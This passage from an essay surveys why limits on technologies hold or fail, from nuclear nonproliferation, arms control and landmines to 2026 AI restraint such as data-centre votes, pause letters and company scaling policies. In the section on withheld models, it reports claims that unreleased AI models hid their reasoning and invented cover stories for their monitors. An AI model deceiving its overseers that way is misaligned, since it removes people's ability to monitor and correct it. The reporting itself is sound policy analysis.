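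In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the council as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the vote and each has a veto. In November Iran's parliament was debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The Russian magazine *Profile* (2026) reported that members had already registered bills to do so.

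Other governments may draw opposite conclusions from the attacks on Iran. Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran, which had no bomb, whereas nobody has attacked North Korea since it tested one, and that is a reason to want the bomb. But the attacks came when Iran was close to having one, and a country that starts now would have to pass through the same dangerous stage, which is a reason not to try.

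### The powers that kept theirs

None of the leading nuclear powers has given up its arsenal. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, counts about 12,187 warheads across nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026 and reports that all nine were modernising their forces. The total has fallen for decades because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising, and the last treaty limits on Russian and US arsenals lapsed in February 2026.

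Most of the countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes were not competing to be first. Many were protected by a nuclear power, which often made them stop. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States or the Soviet Union could have gone without the bomb.

In June 1946, when no other country had nuclear weapons, the United States proposed to give up its own. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own and control all the materials and activities that could lead to a bomb. According to Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*, countries that broke the rules would face automatic penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would destroy its weapons only after this system was working.

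The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. It would not give up its veto or let foreigners inspect its industry. In December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

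*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) brings together researchers' explanations for the plan's failure. One analysis concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another, which Dafoe co-wrote, also cites growing hostility between the two countries, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

The order of the steps would have been a problem even with more goodwill. The Soviet Union had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb and the knowledge to make more. If the Americans had gone first, they would have had to trust a closed country with many places to hide a laboratory. Joseph Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, in which case no order would have worked.

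### What AI researchers take from this history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some treat the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead. Others find it encouraging that governments discussed such a plan at all, because a shocking new technology may briefly make radical ideas respectable. The philosopher Toby Ord cites the Soviet spies in the American bomb project to argue that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to keep its lead while it stopped to work on safety, because rivals would stay close behind.

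Several of the works propose an inspectorate for AI modelled on the IAEA, or controls on advanced chips like those on uranium. Critics answer that AI, unlike a bomb, has uses throughout the economy. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, private companies develop most AI, and methods change faster than institutions can. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while in 1945 everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima.

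Hatz accepts most of these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it helps to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is fair, though by this standard almost any comparison would be useful. She divides the literature into work on early control, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these is mainly about why individual countries stopped short, which is the part of nuclear history that shows the most restraint.

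One of the reviewed works argues that the superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from anyone else. The United States and China have no such shared view of AI yet. Maas also points out that countries have found it easier to drop a technology when it took a long time to develop and made no money until it was finished, as with nuclear weapons. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next.

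## What separates the limits that lasted from those that failed?

Maas's observation comes from a survey of technologies that people delayed, declined or gave up. He describes a list of about 160 candidate cases, which he rated for the strength of the restraint and for relevance to advanced AI. He calls the ratings subjective and says many cases still need much more analysis.

### How far to trust the record

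Long lists of forgone technologies can include products that simply lost to better ones. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog includes the electric car, which sold about as well as the petrol car in America in the 1900s and then declined. He attributes the decline to culture, saying that buyers came to see combustion engines as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But a battery of the time held far less energy than a tank of petrol, which was reason enough for anyone who wanted to drive a long way to choose petrol. The cultural explanation may itself depend on the engineering, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made short trips and needed no hand crank. If buyers chose petrol cars because they were better, the electric car's decline isn't an example of restraint.

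Miscounting of this kind makes restraint look more common than it is, but forgetting cases of restraint, which Maas worries about, makes it look rarer. Nobody knows which error is larger.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a state that abandons a weapon because it doesn't work.

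Jeffrey Heninger studied three such cases for the group: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarizes the lessons. Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year for a thousandth of that amount, but climate scientists and activists have blocked most research. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made it about ten times as expensive to build. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval.

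Korzekwa thinks social norms can be strong enough to hold back valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. Restraint can also reinforce itself, as it did with nuclear reactors, which were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and protest slowed construction and left builders fewer chances to learn how to cut costs. A norm that depends on a small group is more fragile. For example, after Paul Crutzen, a leading climate scientist, published on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

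It is less clear that anybody was strongly tempted. A power company that builds a reactor doesn't get paid for the lives that cleaner air saves, and Pfizer could not have collected most of the value of an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Any one company or government may have turned down far less than the enormous sums at stake for society.

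Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, was more pessimistic. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he looked at bans over the past thousand years and argued that prohibition only postpones a technology. Clancy, who presents arguments for and against the view that technology could have taken a different course, gives one reason Kelly might be right. People can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, so an invention that one group refuses may well appear elsewhere.

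Kelly's claim is hard to test, because any ban still in force could fail later. Many old bans came from a single ruler, church or guild with no power over its neighbours, so their failure is weak evidence about agreements between rivals. A ban that lasts only fifty years can still be worth having, because it protects people during that time and lets them find out whether they still want the ban.

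### Military value and horror

Researchers have studied limits on weapons more systematically. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list 44 attempts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. They rate 27 as at least partly successful and six as outright failures. The others were short-lived, collapsed later or had mixed or unknown results.

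That success rate overstates how well limits work. The list counts the Tokugawa gun policy as a ban that lasted about 250 years, a reading Japanese historians reject. It also includes bans on putting weapons on the Moon and the seabed, where few governments badly wanted them. And it leaves out the weapons nobody tried to limit, which are the great majority, as its two authors acknowledge.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and isn't very useful, and that usefulness matters more than horror. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else does the same job. For a limit to hold, states must also be able to agree on a clear line, keep to it and see whether others do, all of which is easier when few states need to take part.

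They find that it makes little difference whether a limit is legally binding. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from building large numbers of neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing, without any agreement. Fear of retaliation matters more. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed captured soldiers who carried it.

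People aren't always logical about what they consider horrible. Police forces use bullets that expand in the body because these bullets stop an attacker and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies mostly avoid them because states banned their use in war in 1899 and the ban took hold.

### Balloons and submarines

The conference at The Hague that banned expanding bullets also agreed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Delegates feared that aircraft would fly over the front line and bomb undefended cities. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not accept the renewal. In the first weeks of the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Soon all sides were bombing each other's cities.

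The raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people and achieved little militarily, but they convinced British air commanders that a larger campaign could break a country's morale. Between the wars, governments tried again to protect civilians, this time by allowing the bombing only of military targets. But factories, ports and railway stations stood in the middle of cities, and bombs often missed. In 1940 German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Germany in reply, and neither side held back for long after that.

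Scharre and Lamberth contrast the bombing of cities with gas, which the same armies did not use against each other in Europe. A ban on all gas is clear to everyone, whereas a rule against bombing the wrong part of a city is easy to break by accident. The contrast is useful, but it may overstate the importance of clarity, because many commanders also believed that bombing would win the war, and few believed that about gas.

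The submarine rules failed for a more practical reason. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost the concealment it relied on, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at first. Britain then told its merchant captains to fire on submarines that pursued them and to ram any that surfaced, which made obeying very dangerous. Germany alternated between limiting its attacks and lifting the limits until January 1917, when it abandoned them entirely. The United States entered the war that April.

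In 1921–22 Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others refused. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 instead repeated older rules restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow these rules, but within weeks he allowed exceptions. The United States, which had protested about German submarines in the previous war, ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. The dictatorship and the democracy both broke the rules once following them meant losing ships.

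### Why inspection can reveal too much

Rivals who suspect each other of cheating could in principle let inspectors in, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that agreements fail mainly because an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help the other side in a war. This can prevent an agreement even when it should benefit both sides, since an arms race is expensive and may leave them no better placed than before.

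They set this out in a model with two states, one of which might arm in secret. It will keep to a deal that involves no inspectors if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides together. G is how much more the cheat gets by succeeding than by being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly less than one, discounts the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss when the deal ends, and the right side is its expected gain.

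Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1, and δ is close enough to one to ignore. The rival then needs to detect only a third of attempts if G is 50, but almost nine in ten if G is 100. The more a weapon could change the balance of power, the better the monitoring has to be.

If spies and satellites can't see enough to reassure a rival, the state has to admit inspectors. But the inspectors must not learn so much that the rival would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the state can safely allow enough openness to reassure its rival.

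Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Letting inspectors see enough to prove the weapons were gone could have led to Saddam's death, and American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt.

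Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so nobody needed inspectors to count them. Airlines and aircraft factories could switch to military work quickly, and checking them would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its navy feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

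The trade-off eased once during the Cold War because negotiators redesigned the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors of medium-range missiles go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept this itself. The 1987 treaty allowed close inspection at fewer places. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

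Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much money was at stake, but not how much of it better inspections would have saved. Their model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a rival was complying, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

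The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It adds that the United States is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Such delays are a problem for the model, which depends on detection leading to punishment. For example, the United States formally accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the 1987 missile treaty but did not withdraw until 2019.

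### Technologies with civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make inspection hardest. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so this alone can't explain why states limit some and not others. They also consider whether an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how many other uses it has in the armed forces and the economy. The more uses it has, the more secrets an inspector will come across.

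They applied these questions to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| Can outsiders tell military from civilian? | Other uses | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles and early space weapons |
| No | Few | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, either narrow or with inspections; none on the other three |
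| Yes | Many | 16 | Limits in many cases, including warships, often with no inspectors |
| No | Many | 5 | Almost no agreements; the group includes drones and cyber weapons |

Space weapons moved from the first row of the table to the last. In the 1960s the United States could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the two sides discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The talks stalled, although the same governments signed a treaty on missiles in June 1979. Since the rivals and the period were the same, this is good evidence that the technology made a difference.

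The last row is less conclusive than it looks. Its one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count in favour of their theory because it lacks adequate verification. Counting both missing agreements and flawed ones as support makes the theory easy to confirm. But they tried to include every weapon technology that met a fixed rule, which guards against choosing only the cases that fit.

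### Landmines and New START

Rules agreed in 1980 limited where armies could lay anti-personnel landmines, but many armies ignored them. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A campaign that began with six organisations persuaded 122 states to sign a treaty in 1997 that replaced the rules with an outright ban. By 2022 the treaty's members had disposed of over 53 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

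In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty. Ukraine, which the treaty does not allow to withdraw while it is at war, announced that it was suspending its obligations. These governments said that Russia had become much more threatening and that they needed every means of defending their borders. They did not deny that mines maim civilians.

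The Mine Ban Treaty has more than 160 members, but Russia never joined, so neighbours that did join gave up landmines while Russia kept them. They accepted this while they felt safe, and some withdrew when they no longer did. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the threat did not lead every neighbour to withdraw.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had only two parties. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing replaced it.

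New START lapsed because relations between the American and Russian governments had collapsed, and because many Americans no longer wanted a limit that left out China. It should have been one of the easier limits to keep, since missiles and bombers are easy to count and a few extra warheads would have gained either side little. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that ways of checking an agreement matter only once both sides are open to having one. Their openness can change quickly. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman now argues that upheaval at home, such as a new leader, can make an agreement possible.

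### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers has fared much better. By the early 1990s several armies could have built lasers to blind enemy soldiers permanently. In 1995 the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted model, and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. That October, states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Scharre and Lamberth report that nobody has fielded them since, although the ban has no inspectors and many armies have the technology.

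The ban on blinding lasers requires states to give up very little. Armies may still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle the enemy, which puts a soldier out of action in much the same way as blinding. The ban also defines a weapon by what it is designed to do rather than by its power or wavelength, so engineers can't escape it with a new model. Few states had the weapon and they could mostly replace it, so the ban's success is little evidence that states would give up weapons they valued more.

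### The conditions compared

The table below marks the main cases against seven conditions:

- The benefit was small, or something else could supply it.
- Others could see a breach.
- Few groups were capable of using the technology.
- Those involved believed that it was harmful.
- Someone could discipline members who broke the limit.
- A state, an ally or distance protected the group from others who carried on.
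- There was time to recover if restraint proved a mistake.

The marks are rough judgements, and a dash means that the condition hardly applied.

| Limit | Small benefit | Visible breach | Few actors | Belief in harm | Discipline | Protection | Time to recover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish ban on owning cars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Haredi ban on the internet | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gave way to filters |
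| Pause on recombinant DNA | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Kept for seven months |
| Ban on edited embryos | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Mostly kept; one known breach |
| Australian under-16 ban | No | No | No | Partly | No | – | Yes | Weak so far |
| Tokugawa limits on guns | Yes, in peacetime | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, until 1853 | Partly | Lasted until the threat returned |
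| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly kept; huge Soviet breach |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Declared stocks gone; some use |
| States that gave up the bomb | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly lasted |
| Bombing from balloons | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Failed at once |
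| Submarine rules | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Failed in both wars |
| Landmines | Yes, until Russia threatened | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Lasting for most; five have left |
| New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Expired |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | – | Yes | Lasted |

A small or replaceable benefit comes closest to being necessary for a limit to last. No limit in the table lasted long among people who believed they badly needed the technology and had no substitute. The landmine ban and the Tokugawa limits both held until the technology's benefit grew. But a small benefit isn't enough on its own, as New START shows.

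Being able to see breaches matters more when a technology offers greater benefits, as Coe and Vaynman's inequality predicts. The United States gave up germ weapons without inspections but destroyed its chemical stocks under inspection. Seeing a breach does not stop it by itself, however, since German submarines kept sinking merchant ships in 1917 even though everyone could see it happening.

Protection seems necessary for a group that gives up a technology alone beside a dangerous neighbour, but much less so for rivals who give it up together. Every limit that lasted allowed at least some time to recover if something went wrong. People may overlook this condition most easily, because it matters only when something does go wrong. The ban on biological weapons, for example, survived even though Soviet cheating was discovered late.

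The other three conditions seem to help without being essential. Many armies observe the ban on blinding lasers, though nobody disciplines them. The shogunate kept its limits on guns for two centuries without persuading anyone that guns were wrong. Believing that a technology is harmful may matter most at the start, since campaigners could hardly have won a ban on landmines without that belief.

### Why the cases can't settle it

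The table has only 14 cases, while seven conditions that can each be present or absent allow 128 combinations. Several conditions also tend to occur together, so it is often impossible to tell which one affected the outcome. Other authors would choose different conditions. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which also relies on its author's judgement, compares weapons on eight dimensions and stresses that past arms control rarely had to overcome strong commercial demand as well as military demand.

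The most important condition is how valuable the technology was, which is also the easiest to misjudge in hindsight. Poison gas looked promising in 1915 and disappointing by 1939, largely because armies had tried it. If a limit lasts, historians tend to conclude that the technology was never worth much, and if it fails, that it was too valuable to give up. A fair test would use estimates made before the result was known, but nobody has collected them for most of these cases.

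The cases aren't independent either. Old prohibitions on poison helped the bans on gas and germ weapons, and the landmine treaty gave campaigners a model for the cluster bomb treaty. There is especially little evidence on formal verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major international agreements since 1945, outside nuclear arms, that required it, and one of those, on conventional forces in Europe, has since collapsed.

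Judgments of success also depend on their timing. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth rated the landmine treaty as generally successful and New START as successful. Less than four years later, five of Russia's neighbours had left the landmine treaty and New START had expired.

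## Who has held back from advanced AI so far?

Limits on AI are only a few years old, so any conclusion about them may become outdated even sooner than one about landmines. Some limit use, as when a school blocks a chatbot. Others limit release, as when a company keeps a model from its customers, or development, as when a company decides not to train a model. Campaigners who fear superintelligence want to limit development, but most of those who have held back so far have limited use or release.

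### Writers, schools and reviewers

In 2024 the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman asked in *The Amish approach to AI* whether scholars and writers had any hope of slowing AI down. He proposed "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what purposes people want AI to serve and whether the changes would be worth the downsides.

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents Hollywood screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio can't make a writer use AI or count AI-generated text as a writer's source material, though a writer may choose to use AI if the studio consents. The agreement is a small example of mutual restraint enforced by a union. It bound all the major studios at once, so none of them had to fear that a rival would save money by replacing its writers.

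Schools have found it harder to keep restrictions in place. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their own devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the block that May, when the head of the school system said that the initial fear had overlooked the technology's potential. Pupils could still use it at home during the block. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health banned scientists who review grant applications from using generative AI for their critiques, because uploading an application would breach its confidentiality. A reviewer working alone could easily break this rule unnoticed.

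Like Amish churches, these groups restricted a technology by place and purpose and let people use it elsewhere. None of them tried to stop anyone from building it.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC for that count and Bloomberg for the finding that only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 measures decided between January and mid-November went against development.

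Most of the pressure came from residents. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that by September officials had scheduled 38 measures for the year, 31 of which citizens' petitions had put on the ballot. Some measures were outright bans, and others were temporary moratoriums or zoning decisions. Nine were only advisory.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) adds water use and air pollution to these concerns. People might raise most of these objections to any large factory. A town that turns away a data centre doesn't give up AI, because its residents can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere.

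The votes resemble Amish practice in that the people who would have to live beside a data center decided about it, often before it arrived. But a town controls only its own land, and the company can try the next county. Local refusals would slow frontier AI only if they became common enough to leave companies short of computing power, and a few dozen measures in a year are far too few to do that.

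### Models and findings kept back

Companies have withheld AI models since at least February 2019. That month, OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. Two young researchers published their own copy that August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

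The dangers are now more concrete. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill. The company still planned to release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the strongest of those skills to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has also restricted access to its Mythos models.

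Sometimes a company withholds what a model has found. In July Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to discover better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, and they published the details. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic and OpenAI were more careful on 5 December. They announced jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

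This secrecy gives other people time to replace the weak algorithms. It probably won't last, because two companies made the discovery separately and a third could do the same. Even so, a few months' delay may be enough when the purpose is to repair something, though it would achieve little if the purpose were to keep the knowledge secret permanently.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that their companies should release their strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Staff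 were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

There is evidence for Anthropic's point about internal models. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A company that doesn't release its best model can still use it to build a stronger one, while outsiders know less about both. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not by itself slow development.

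### Pause letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company is known to have paused in response. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

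The letter called for mutual restraint but didn't propose a way to arrange it. A company that stopped first would have had no assurance that the others would follow and no way to check whether they had.

The institute's statement of October 2025 went further and asked for a prohibition on superintelligence with no fixed end. Development has sped up since then. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. METR had seen internal data and interviewed staff, and it believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

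In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics quickly accused the signatories of naivety about China and of trying to shape regulation for their own benefit. Critics also asked why an industry wanted Washington to stop work that it could stop on its own.

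The last complaint is fair to the companies' leaders, but it ignores the difference between abstaining alone and mutual restraint. A chief executive can, without contradiction, refuse to stop alone and ask for a rule that would stop everybody. The statement was also more cautious than the headlines suggested. As quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it was a request for help developing "the technical and governance tools" needed for pacing, which stops short of a request for anyone to slow down.

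### Resignations

Employees can stop working on advanced AI before their employers do. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. On the day the company's shares began trading in November, he spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October.

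On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei (2026) argues the opposite in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that a careful company at the frontier can lead the others to raise their safety standards. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

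Neither side has much evidence. Amodei relies on his own experience of hiring, and he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. People who resign on principle are really abstaining, because they give up well-paid and interesting work, but their employers can hire replacements who may be less worried about safety. Resignations seem more likely to matter by informing the public than by depriving a company of labour.

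### What the companies promise

The leading companies have written policies on when they would hold a model back. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the old version, the company set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability and committed to pausing if it did not have them. The new version removed that commitment.

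Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues against pausing alone on grounds of competition, an argument the company had once promised to resist. If one developer paused while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

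Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promise, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because the October 2024 version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. The company had also made smaller changes that loosened the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next level of danger in advance, and in May it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

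Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
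- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but this is a statement of intent rather than a promise.

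The second promise amounts to an assurance game, since Anthropic commits to being careful if everyone else is. One careless competitor would therefore release it from the promise, and it would have to judge its rivals' safety largely from what they chose to reveal.

OpenAI and Google have made similar reservations. The table shows Anthropic's current policy alongside the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google's policies in which those reservations appeared.

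| Company and version | When it would hold back | What it says about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Promises to delay only if it is well ahead or all its close rivals are careful | Cannot commit to its recommendations for the whole industry by itself |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halts development at its "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
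| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May put a model on hold if available safeguards are not good enough | May not adopt the measures unless other companies adopt similar ones |

OpenAI added that before relaxing anything it would confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google softened its wording. In 2024 it wrote that it would suspend work or add further tests if safeguards were not ready, and in 2025 it wrote that it might suspend work.

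All three companies therefore make their caution depend partly on one another's. This is reasonable for any one of them, but together the clauses mean that a single reckless developer could lead all three to loosen their rules. Each company has set conditions under which it might relax its own limits, but the three have not made an agreement on mutual restraint.

### Anthropic's delay

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. He said no particular incident had caused the decision, and the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic would use the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how well it acts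 as people intend. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Reporters disagreed about what Anthropic had held back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while ABC News described a delay in training. Postponing pretraining is more significant because it delays development itself. But researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so Anthropic may recover some of the lost time.

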